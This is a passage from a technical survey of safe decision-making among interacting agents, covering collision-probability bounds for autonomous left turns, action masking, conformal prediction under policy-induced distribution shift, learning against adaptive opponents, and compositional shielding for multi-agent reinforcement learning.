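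There is also a problem with the standard deviation itself. The bound concerns the largest deviation over the whole turn, which usually exceeds the deviation at any one moment. For 25 independent Gaussian errors of equal size, the largest is typically about 2.2 standard deviations. A designer who measured σ at single moments would then understate the bound by a factor of about five. If the deviation instead builds up from independent errors, each added to the last, the two-sided bound of 1/κ² does hold for the largest deviation, provided the designer uses the standard deviation at the final step for both the bound and the margin. The safest choice is to record the largest deviation in each trajectory and use the root mean square of those values as σ. (Conformal prediction, which the next section covers, works directly from recorded errors and needs no standard deviation.)

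Finally, the bound covers one prediction, but the car makes a new one every 0.2 seconds until it finds a gap. Suppose there is never a safe gap, and each check falsely detects one with probability 0.0085. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false detection in 100 checks would be about 57%, and a car that enters the first gap it detects would act on it. Errors 0.2 seconds apart are strongly correlated, so the true figure would be much lower, but it could still be well above 0.0085.

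### Left turns in simulation

Isele and colleagues tested the method in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. On roads with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, a new car appeared with probability 0.1 each second. They used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action, and trained each network on 20,000 simulated turns. They aimed for a prediction margin of six standard deviations, wider than in their worked example. With that margin and no assumption about evasive drivers, the halved bound is about 0.014 per car.

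They gave the networks two different objectives. One network earned 1 for completing the turn and lost 0.1 for every step in which a traffic car was braking. The other earned 0.1 × (d − 10), where d was its smallest distance in metres from any traffic car, up to 50 metres. If it had not turned by the 20-second limit, it received a penalty of −1, −5 or −10 instead. With the mildest penalty, passing 4 metres from another car scored −0.6, which was still better than the −1 for running out of time.

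They recorded no collisions during training. In the distance network's early runs, many turns came within 10 metres of another car. After about 7,000 runs, this cluster of close passes had disappeared and more turns left a gap of about 20 metres. Timeouts became more common as training went on. A larger penalty could reduce them, but very large penalties disrupted learning.

They then evaluated each policy on 1,000 runs. The distance network left much more room on average than a policy that chose at random among the permitted actions, while the braking network left only slightly more. The braking network caused the least braking, though the distance network also reduced it. The middle of a gap between two cars is best for distance, while the front, close behind the first car, is best for sparing the second car from braking. A simple rule of going whenever the prediction was clear, with a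 wider fixed margin, did much worse than the trained networks.

The distance network also adapted to traffic. When there were few cars, it often waited briefly after the prediction module had cleared it to go. In dense traffic, it was more likely to take the first opening.

Isele and colleagues then ran the distance network on a real car at the T-junction, using six lidar sensors and three radars to detect traffic. They report no collision counts, distances or number of turns from this trial, so it shows that the system can run on a car but not how safe it is.

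### What 20,000 runs without a collision show

If each run ends in a collision with probability c, the chance of 20,000 independent runs without one is (1 − c)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when c is about 0.00015. From the training record, we can therefore be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 0.00015. This is far below the 0.043 in the worked example, but a car that made ten such turns a day with a collision rate of 0.00015 would still crash about once every two years.

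This calculation requires the runs to be independent and identically distributed. The network's policy kept changing between runs, so the limit applies at best to the average over all the policies used. Each evaluation used a fixed policy, but even 1,000 runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

The result also applies only to the simulator's drivers. They followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with some random imperfection. IDM sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Driving is a Game* that constant-velocity predictions come close to the behaviour of IDM drivers, but also note that IDM does not realistically reflect human driving. Prediction may therefore have been easier in the left-turn experiment than it would be on a road.

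Later tests suggest that this matters. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced IDM drivers with ones trained on real traffic data and retested 14 driving systems. Nearly all the scores fell, but many systems did better in lane changes and turns because the learned drivers react to cars in adjacent lanes, which IDM drivers ignore. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies against copies of themselves. The policies had almost no collisions with the copies but about ten times as many with IDM traffic, and longer training did not close the gap. A collision rate measured in one kind of traffic may therefore reveal little about the rate in another, though these policies had no prediction mask, so the result doesn't show how a masked policy would do.

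### Masking by a computed danger probability

Bouton and colleagues replaced the margins with a direct calculation. They modeled how the other car and the pedestrian move, then used value iteration to find the highest probability of completing the turn without a collision after each action. The mask permits an action only if this probability exceeds 0.9999. If no action qualifies, the car takes the safest one.

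For scenes with both another car and a pedestrian, they avoided the large joint calculation by permitting only actions that were safe with respect to each separately. If no action met both conditions, the controlled car braked hard. The table shows the results of 10,000 simulated runs of this scene.

| Policy | Collision rate | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
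| Learned, no mask | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0% | 87.3 |
| Learned, with mask | 0% | 28.5 |

The random policy shows that the safety came from the mask, while learning made the car faster. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more runs might produce collisions. Confirming a collision rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a collision. The mask also checks each step separately, so a policy could in principle take a risk of almost 0.0001 at every step, which adds up to nearly 0.003 over 28 steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) applies the same kind of mask to more complex city scenes.

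### Adjusting confidence during the run

A fixed distribution describes drivers in general, but the driver at the junction may be unusual. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let a robot adjust how far it trusts its model of a person while it watches that person move. The model gives each action u in state x a value Q(x, u), which is higher the better the action serves the person's presumed goal. The probability of the action is then

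P(u | x) = e^(βQ(x, u)) / (sum of e^(βQ(x, u′)) over all actions u′).

The person is equally likely to take any action when β is 0, and almost always takes the best action when β is large. Economists and psychologists usually interpret β as a measure of how rational someone is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. The robot updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule after each action it observes.

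In the crossing game, suppose the model assigns the other driver a value of 1 for Wait and 0 for Go, and the ego agent initially considers β = 0 and β = 3 equally likely. The driver goes with probability 0.5 if β = 0 and about 0.05 if β = 3, so the ego agent predicts q = 0.27 and may go with probability up to p = 0.91 at a threshold of 0.05. If it sees the driver wait once, its prediction falls to 0.20, and it may go with probability 1 at the next junction. If it sees the driver go, its prediction rises to 0.46, and the limit on p falls to 0.54.

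Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying around them with a collision threshold of 1%. In one setting, people had to step around a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include. The drone that adjusted its confidence in that model almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with fixed high or low confidence came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goal.

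To save time, the drone uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as its estimate for the entire path, so the true probability over the whole flight can exceed the 1% threshold. If a person might step into the drone's way at any one of ten moments, with a 1% chance for each, the estimate is 1% but the true probability can be 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on the drone to replan as the risk becomes clearer.

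Low confidence also makes the ego agent predict random behaviour, which is not the worst case. Suppose the driver in the crossing game always goes. The ego agent's belief moves towards β = 0, its predicted probability that the driver goes never exceeds 0.5, and it is allowed to go half the time. The danger probability is then 0.1, twice the threshold.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) solves this by combining the human model with a worst-case calculation. The robot car ignores human movements to which the model assigns a very low probability and guards against the worst of the rest. If the model stops fitting, it no longer assigns a very low probability to any movement, and the car returns to the full worst-case calculation. In the crossing game, suppose the ego agent ignores Go when its predicted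 probability is below 0.1. It then has to keep p at or below 0.25 until it has seen the driver wait four times in a row. After that it may always go. If the driver goes at the next junction, the predicted probability of Go rises to about 0.25 and the limit returns. After seven waits in a row, a single Go would not restore the limit.

Tian and colleagues model human driving as a game in which one driver leads and the other responds. The car estimates both β and which role the human has taken. If a collision is about to become unavoidable under the remaining human movements, a safety controller overrides the car's planner. The table shows the average number of steps with an override when the car merged into a simulated roundabout, over 20 interactions with each type of driver.

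| Simulated driver | Full worst case | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows it with some noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the robot car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither method had a collision. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate, so that the car always trusted its model, the car collided in 25% of its interactions with the driver who ignored it. This suggests that the confidence estimate helped prevent collisions, but twenty interactions are too few to establish a low danger probability, since even having no collisions is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 14%.

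Adjusting confidence in the model helps only if the model fits some drivers. In another test, the car kept the confidence estimate but used a model in which humans never react to the car. Even with the most predictable driver, it overrode the planner for 24.7 steps on average, slightly more than under the full worst-case calculation, because reactive drivers never matched the model and confidence in it stayed low.

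Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. Their method flagged fewer of these as unsafe than the full worst-case calculation did. But in a replay, the other driver's movements are fixed, so the test can't show how that driver would have responded if the robot had braked or gone first.

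## When the others react, learn or conceal their policy

Recorded traffic shows how drivers behaved towards whoever was on the road at the time. If the ego agent changes its policy, those drivers may change theirs, and a danger probability calculated from the recordings may no longer be accurate.

Suppose the other drivers at the crossing become more assertive when the ego agent does, so that q = 0.1 + 0.6p. An ego agent that goes a tenth of the time faces q = 0.16. If it treats this as a fixed distribution, as Isele and colleagues do, it calculates that always going has a danger probability of 0.032. But once it always goes, q rises to 0.7 and the danger probability is 0.14. The highest safe p is about 0.57, which the agent could not learn from any amount of data gathered at p = 0.1. Researchers call this change in q policy-induced distribution shift.

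### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to build a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. It works for errors of any distribution. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong a prediction was. For collision avoidance, a suitable score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any step of a run.
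2. Record the scores of n calibration runs, which the designer did not use to train the predictor.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed error rate.
4. Use that score as the radius of a region around each new prediction, and plan a path that stays clear of the region.

With 99 runs and an error rate of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest score. If the new run is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list of all 100 scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and so of not exceeding the radius. With fewer than 19 runs at this error rate, the position is larger than the number of runs, and the method gives no finite radius.

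The argument assumes that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds for independent runs from one distribution, but usually not for runs from before and after a policy change, because the other agents may have reacted to the change.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Some sets happen to contain too few large errors. About 44% of sets of 99 runs give a radius that more than 5% of new runs will exceed. A designer who plans to use one radius many times therefore needs a second number, ε, to limit the chance of collecting such a set.

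### Recalibrating after every policy change

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal prediction to an agent whose policy changes. Its running example is a car passing a pedestrian. The car has a fixed prediction of the pedestrian's path and a safety radius r. The car's policy is the plan that best meets its objective while keeping the required distance from every point within r of the predicted path, so a smaller radius allows a more direct route.

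The car starts with a radius known to be safe, for example one so large that it is valid for any policy the car might use. It deploys the resulting policy for n runs and calculates the radius c that would have been enough for those runs. It can't simply switch to c, because a new radius means a new policy, and the pedestrian may react to it. The method therefore adds the furthest that the policy change could move the pedestrian:

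r′ ≥ c + L × (change in policy).

Here r′ is the next radius, the change in policy is the largest change in the car's control input at any step, and L is a reaction limit, the most the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of policy change.

The requirement is circular, since the new policy itself depends on r′. The car can search numerically for the smallest r′ that works. If the designer also knows how much the plan changes per metre of radius, there is a formula. Multiplying that figure by L gives a gain g (κ in the paper), which is the furthest the pedestrian's path can shift per metre of change in the radius. If g is below 1, the smallest radius that is sure to meet the requirement is

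- r′ = (c + gr)/(1 + g) if c is at most r;
- r′ = (c − gr)/(1 − g) if c is greater than r.

For example, if r is 2 metres, c is 1 metre and g is 0.25, the next radius is 1.2 metres. Reducing the radius by 0.8 metres can move the pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres, and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

The car then deploys the new policy, recalibrates and repeats. In each round, with probability at least 1 − ε over the calibration runs, the next policy has a danger probability of at most α. This guarantee requires a plan to exist for the new radius, but it doesn't require the radius to settle. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that, apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most 2g/(1 − g). Their proof that the radius settles needs this factor to be below 1, which means g must be below 1/3.

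### The cost in data

To allow for misleading calibration sets, the method replaces α with a stricter error rate,

α − √(ln(1/ε)/(2n)).

If α and ε are both 0.05, this is positive only when n is greater than 599, so the formula gives no bound with fewer than 600 runs. With exactly 600, the radius is the largest error in any of the runs.

Many of these runs are needed only because of the formula. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses an exact binomial calculation, which needs only 59 runs for the same guarantee. Using the largest of 59 scores fails only if none of the runs falls in the worst 5%, which has probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The table shows the smallest number of runs per round for ε = 0.05.

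| Allowed error rate | First formula | Binomial calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 29 |
| 5% | 600 | 59 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 1.5 million | 2,995 |

These are runs of a deployed policy, so at a 5% limit, 600 runs could include about 30 crashes. If calibration also fails 5% of the time, and the policy could then be arbitrarily dangerous, the overall probability of danger is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, nearly twice the intended limit. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one calibration fails could be as high as about 40%.

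### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. In the first, a car had to stay at least 0.8 units from a pedestrian who moved away as it came closer. They deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. With 1,000 runs per round, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, the car's plan scored better on its objective, and the pedestrian stayed within the region at least the targeted 90% of the time.

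They also tried recalibrating without the correction for reactions. In early rounds the region almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path, though it did so more often once the radius had stabilised. Calibrating once on a pedestrian who didn't react gave a radius of about 0.54, and the region again almost always failed to contain the whole path. A failure here means that the pedestrian left the region, not that the car hit them. The simulated pedestrian reacted by moving away from the car, so leaving the region could even have made a collision less likely.

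In the second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after the first round and to about 1 metre by the fifth, while the reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The gain g was 0.6, above the convergence proof's limit of 1/3. The radius could still settle because the proof's factor is smaller when the radius is shrinking: 2g/(1 + g), or 0.75 here.

There were no collisions in the quadcopter test, even with methods that didn't account for reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say this is because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in training and hardly changed their behaviour. The test therefore shows that their method can reduce excess caution, but not that its correction prevents crashes.

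They calculated a 90% radius for each of the five quadcopters and used the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for each quadcopter but, by the union bound, only 50% for all five together. Scoring each run by the largest error of any quadcopter would guarantee 90% for all five.

### Recalibrating without a reaction limit

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly without adding a correction. Their ego agent starts with no allowance for prediction errors, collects runs, calculates new radii and adjusts its current radii most of the way towards the new ones. The process converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1: how much the radii change when the distribution of runs changes, and how much that distribution changes when the radii change.

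The safety guarantee applies at the fixed point, where recalibrating no longer changes anything. Earlier rounds may be unsafe. In the reactive crossing game, an ego agent that measures q exactly and then sets p to the highest value that looks safe goes through this sequence:

| Round | p | Actual q | Danger probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.022 |
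| 4 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.031 |

The values close in on p = 0.57, but every second round breaks the threshold of 0.05.

The ego agent can avoid this if it knows a reaction limit. Suppose q changes by at most as much as p does. From p = 0.1 and q = 0.16, the agent chooses the largest p′ for which p′ × (0.16 + p′ − 0.1) is at most 0.25, which is 0.47. In the next two rounds it chooses 0.55 and 0.56, and the danger probability never exceeds 0.05.

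Binny and Dixit tested their method on simulated vehicles that had to cross a shared space without colliding. They counted a run as a success if the ego agent reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicle crashed.

| Method | Two agents, collisions | Two agents, success | Three agents, collisions | Three agents, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for errors | 43% | 57% | 35.2% | 24.5% |
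| One calibration | 0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with predictor retrained | 1.5% | 97% | 0% | 97% |

With two agents, a single calibration made the ego agent so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. With three agents, all using the method, a single calibration made the regions too small, and 40% of positions fell outside them against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration reduced this to 11%, or 7% with retraining. Ignoring the other agents' reactions can therefore make the radius too large or too small.

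The two-agent figures come from 200 test runs, so the difference between 0.5% and 1.5% is only two collisions. Convergence also did not last in the three-agent case without retraining, where the regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the fourth round.

### Teams that calibrate together

Cherenson and Panagou extend the corrected approach to teams of cooperating robots. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore gives each class of robot one score per mission. If four out of five robots must stay within their error limits, the score is the fourth smallest of their five errors. With six robots per mission, 300 missions provide 300 data points for each class, however many robots are in the class.

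The robots agree on a quantile of the errors by exchanging numbers with their neighbours, so no central computer needs to collect them. If they stop early, the result is conservative. If no new safety margins meet the requirement, the team returns to its initial ones.

In one simulation, ground robots and drones had to keep formation while avoiding obstacles. The full method kept coverage above its 90% target. When Cherenson and Panagou removed the correction for reactions, coverage fell below the target and fewer robots avoided the obstacles. This is better evidence for the correction than the quadcopter test, because here leaving it out did lead to collisions.

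### Where does the reaction limit come from?

The guarantees in early rounds depend on knowing how strongly the others can react. This is feasible for a team with one designer. In a simulation where drones shared a load, Cherenson and Panagou derived the limit on these reactions from the equations of the drones' controllers, and every reaction they measured was below it. A designer has no such equations for agents outside the team. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, a 2026 follow-up on feedback controllers, also assumes a known bound of this kind for any two policies.

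If the ego agent underestimates the limit, it loses the protection. In the reactive crossing game, q changes by 0.6 per unit of p, so the true limit is 0.6. If the ego agent believes the limit is 0.3, it moves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.72. The other driver then goes 53% of the time, and the danger probability is 0.077.

A cautious estimate can be useless over long horizons. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive their limit by adding up the effects of each step, and it grows exponentially with the horizon. If differences in the pedestrian's position can grow by 10% per step, a push of one unit at every step can add up to 1,164 units after 50 steps, compared with 50 if differences don't grow. As a practical alternative, they suggest measuring reactions at a range of radii and using the steepest change. This requires trying policies that the method has not yet shown to be safe, so it is best done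 in simulation. The result then depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

Some reactions have no finite limit of this kind. A driver may brake for a car approaching at 30 kilometres per hour but pull out in front of one approaching at 29. A tiny change in the ego agent's policy then moves that driver's path by many metres. Binny and Dixit's condition is easier to meet here because it concerns the whole distribution. If drivers have different cut-off speeds, a small policy change affects only a few of them.

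Another option is to reweight runs collected under the old policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which also starts from a policy known to be safe, describes methods that do this using knowledge of how the distribution changed. If the other agents respond only to what they see during a run, and always in the same way, their action probabilities in that run are the same under the old and new policies. The run's weight is then the probability of the ego agent's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one.

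This avoids a reaction limit but can require a lot of data. Suppose each run has ten crossings and the ego agent wants to raise p from 0.1 to 0.5. Five Gos is the most common number under the new policy, but it occurs in only about one in 670 runs under the old one. The method also fails if drivers react to the ego agent's reputation, since they may behave differently even after seeing the same actions.

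The ego agent can directly observe the causes of some shifts. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, train a model to generate artificial runs for the current traffic density or visibility, then enlarge the radius to allow for errors in the model. They also note that adaptive conformal methods, which adjust the radius as errors arrive, guarantee only an average error rate over time. For example, a 5% average over 100 days can be met even if every prediction fails on five of them.

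### A driver who waits 599 times

So far, the other agents have reacted to the ego agent's current policy. They may also learn over time or hide their intentions. Suppose a driver waits at 599 crossings and goes at every crossing after that. At crossing 600, the ego agent has the same evidence as if the driver always waited, so any rule for choosing p from past observations gives the same p in both cases. If that p is above 0.25, the danger probability against the driver who goes is above 0.05.

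Collecting more data doesn't help, because the driver could just as well wait for 6,000 crossings. A self-driving car that receives a software update overnight could behave the same way without any intent to deceive.

A prior belief doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the ego agent initially gives a 1% chance that the driver will switch at crossing 600 and a 99% chance that the driver always waits. The driver waits at the first 599 crossings in both cases, so seeing those waits leaves the 1% unchanged. The ego agent then predicts q = 0.01 and always goes. The danger probability is 0.002 averaged over its beliefs, but 0.2 against the driver who switches.

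The ego agent needs an assumption that rules out such a driver to do better than the worst-case limit of p = 0.25. The table shows what the agent is allowed to do at crossing 600 after 599 waits in a row. Statistical conclusions hold with 95% confidence.

| Assumption about the other driver | Highest possible q | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 |
| Same q at every crossing | 0.005 | 1 |
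| Always waits, goes half the time or always goes | 0 | 1 |
| q rises by at most 0.01 per crossing | 0.24 | 1 |
| q rises by at most 0.02 per crossing | 0.34 | 0.73 |

The first useful assumption is stationarity, which means that q is constant. It makes learning fast, since 11 waits in a row give 95% confidence that q is at most 0.25. Exchangeability has a similar effect. If all 600 crossings are exchangeable, a single Go is equally likely to come at any of them, so the chance that it comes only at the last is at most 1 in 600.

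A finite list of types can make learning even faster, provided the true type is on it. One wait rules out the driver who always goes, and the driver who goes half the time has only a 3% chance of waiting five times in a row. The list works only because it leaves out the driver who switches. Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh use a continuous version of this idea in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*. They assume that every other agent mixes two standard exploration strategies, and estimate three unknown numbers from its behaviour. They consider the assumption mild because the mixture covers many common policies, but it does not cover a planned switch.

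If q can change over time, even at a limited rate, old observations lose their value. Suppose q can rise by 0.01 per crossing. The driver could have started rising from zero 23 crossings ago and still have about a 5% chance of waiting every time. Nothing the ego agent saw before then helps rule this out, so even after a million waits, q could be as high as 0.24 at the next crossing. If q can rise twice as fast, always going is no longer safe.

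### Can rational agents learn to predict each other?

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved that in some games rational agents can't learn each other's policies, whatever learning rule they use.

Foster and Young base their argument on games like matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both play each side half the time. But a rational player randomises only when both sides are equally good. Foster and Young add small random amounts to each player's payoffs, hidden from the other player, so exact ties almost never happen. A player who correctly expects the opponent to mix almost evenly still prefers one side and plays it with certainty, which makes the opponent's prediction of an even mix wrong. If the opponent notices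 and adapts, the first player's prediction becomes wrong too. The players' predictions therefore keep missing by a substantial amount for a positive fraction of the time.

Nachbar (1997) found a related conflict in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. Suppose each player can learn to predict any policy in some set, and the two players' sets are similar and varied enough. In many repeated games, the best reply to such beliefs then lies outside these sets, so a player who optimises uses a policy that the other was not prepared to learn.

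Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved a positive result under stronger assumptions. If each player's initial beliefs give some weight to what the others actually do, the players' predictions eventually become accurate. That may be too late for safety. For example, an ego agent that gives 1% weight to the driver who switches at crossing 600 will predict that driver correctly only from crossing 601.

None of this rules out a safety bound, because a bound doesn't require accurate prediction. At the crossing, it is enough to know that q is at most 0.25. On the narrow track, a driver who tosses a fair coin has a danger probability of 0.04 without predicting anything. The impossibility results also concern particular kinds of games. Two drivers who both want to avoid a crash may be much easier to predict than two players of matching pennies.

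### Learning against opponents who change

Research on learning in stochastic games usually measures regret, which is how much less reward the learner earned than the best fixed policy in hindsight would have. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that if the learner sees only the opponent's actions, the number of runs needed for low regret can grow exponentially with their length. This is true even if the opponent's policy never changes, as long as it depends on history. For runs of 30 steps, the learner may need about a billion (2³⁰) runs.

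The difficulty arises because the opponent's memory acts as a hidden part of the environment. An opponent who secretly picks one of a few memoryless policies at the start of each run causes the same problem. If the opponent instead reveals its policy after every run, the learner can compete with the best memoryless policy using a reasonable number of runs, though the computation can still be prohibitive. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) similarly shows that finding the best reply to a history-dependent opponent is computationally hard, assuming that a standard problem in learning theory is hard.

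Ordinary regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the opponent would have responded to a different policy. Suppose that if the ego agent goes at the first crossing, the other driver always goes from then on. The ego agent can't discover this without triggering it, and can't undo it afterwards. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, therefore study policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what it would have received if it had used another policy from the start and the opponent had responded to that policy.

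| What the opponent can do | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Remember everything | Can grow in proportion to the number of runs |
| Remember a few runs, but change how it responds | Can be exponential in the length of a run |
| Remember a few runs and always respond by the same rule | Can grow with the number of policies the learner could use |
| Also respond similarly to similar policies | Grows with the square root of the number of runs |

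The third row is still a serious obstacle. With two actions, five states and ten steps, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies that depend on the state and step, and without some link between the responses to different policies, we learn nothing about one by trying another. The assumption in the last row removes this obstacle by providing such a link, much as the reaction limit does in conformal prediction.

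An agent with low regret can still be unsafe. If each crash lowers the reward by 1, regret equal to the square root of the number of runs allows 100 crashes in 10,000 runs, and all of them could happen in the first 100. A safe agent can also have high regret, because a worst-case danger bound doesn't require the ego agent to exploit a harmless opponent. Liu and colleagues contrast their goal with the weaker one of earning at least what the learner could guarantee against any opponent, which earlier algorithms achieve efficiently. A worst-case danger bound is a goal of this weaker kind.

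Checking a single policy can be easy even when finding the best one is hard. Suppose the opponent secretly picks one of its policies at random before each run, as in the hard case of Liu and colleagues. If the ego agent's policy is fixed, the runs are still independent and identically distributed. 59 runs without a crash then give 95% confidence that the policy's danger probability is at most 0.05, however complicated the opponent is. Checking 1,000 candidate policies at the same overall confidence takes 194 crash-free runs for each one. But an opponent that can change how it picks its policy after the check can avoid a crash in all 194 runs and still cause one in the next.

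## Agents that share rules or train together

Drivers who have agreed on rules, or whose designer trained them as a team, know something about each other's policies. In the crossing game with a threshold of 0.05, a driver who guards against the worst case can go at most a quarter of the time. If both drivers do this, the danger probability is only 0.0125, a quarter of what the threshold allows. The table shows what they gain from a mutual promise and from a shared traffic light.

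| Arrangement | How often each driver goes | Danger probability | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guard against the worst case | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.24 |
| Both promise to go at most half the time | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Both obey a traffic light | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The promise to go at most half the time is hard to check, because no single Go breaks it. An observer needs about 150 crossings to tell a driver who goes 60% of the time from one who goes 50% of the time, even with a test that misses the cheat one time in five and wrongly flags an honest driver one time in twenty. A promise to wait on red is easier to check, because one crossing can expose a cheat, and a shield can enforce it by blocking Go whenever the light is red.

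### From one central shield to many local ones

A central shield checks the actions that all the agents propose and blocks unsafe combinations. If the designer tolerates no risk at the crossing, it has to block only one combination, Go with Go. But it has to communicate with every agent at every step, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) report in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that central shielding has failed in practice with as few as two agents.

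In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues divided the state space into regions and gave each region its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise must stay where it is. Xiao and colleagues point out that because these shields don't share information, they also block harmless moves, and agents get stuck at the borders.

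*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into one local shield per agent, with no communication between them. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the method as starting from one joint action known to be safe in each situation. The method then enlarges each agent's set of allowed actions step by step, as long as every combination of allowed actions stays safe.

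At the crossing, the method could start by allowing both drivers only to wait. It can then add Go for the ego agent, since the other driver may only wait, but it can't also add Go for the other driver, because both could then go at once. The ego agent can therefore cross at any time, while the other driver never can. The roles are reversed if the method starts with the other driver. A cruder method allows an action only if it is safe whatever the teammates do, so it never allows either driver to go.

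Like the single-agent shields of Heck and colleagues, local shields can't do better than this at a single crossing, because they always allow every combination of the actions permitted to each agent. The safe pairs don't have this form, since they include every combination except Go with Go.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, let each agent's shield rely on guarantees about other agents' behaviour. In their example, the environment drives the front car in a line, and each car behind it chooses every second whether to brake, coast or accelerate. Each following car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Two cars that touch are damaged and stop.

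If each car's shield is based only on the gap in front, no safe shield exists for any car except the last. A car in the middle can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and once it is damaged and stationary, it can't keep its distance from the car ahead. Seeing the car behind would not help, because the middle car can't control it.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore compute each car's shield under the assumption that the car behind will never hit it. The proof starts with the last car, which has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee the gap in front without any assumption. That guarantee provides the assumption needed for the next car's shield, and the same step repeats up to the front of the line. The cars don't have to communicate on the road, because the guarantees already determine which car is responsible for which gap. The method also reduced the time to compute the shields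 from hours to seconds, since each calculation involves only a few variables.

The designer has to supply the promises, and no agent can rely, even indirectly, on another agent that relies on it. This suits a line of cars, where each driver is responsible for the gap ahead, but it may not suit a junction, where two drivers might need to rely on each other.

### Contracts in which everyone relies on everyone

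A proof can be circular when agents rely on each other. Suppose two drivers each promise to stay in lane as long as the other does. If both leave their lanes at the same moment, neither has broken their promise, but they may still crash.

Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking all the promises together. They define a contract as a list of promises, one per agent, which together must imply the safety rule for the whole team. They write both the rule and the promises in a form of temporal logic that can express requirements such as "always wait on red" or "stay on the plate until the runner has reached the goal". If a run breaks such a requirement, some finite part of the run is enough to prove it.

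To check a contract, a computer goes through these steps:

1. It builds a monitor for each promise, a small automaton that enters a bad state once the agent has broken the promise beyond repair.
2. It lists every combination of a game state and the states of all the monitors.
3. It removes each combination in which a monitor is in a bad state.
4. It removes each combination for which no suitable masks exist. A mask is the set of actions that one agent may take. The masks are suitable if each contains at least one action, and if every joint action they allow leads to a combination still on the list, whatever chance does.
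5. It repeats step 4 until there is nothing left to remove.

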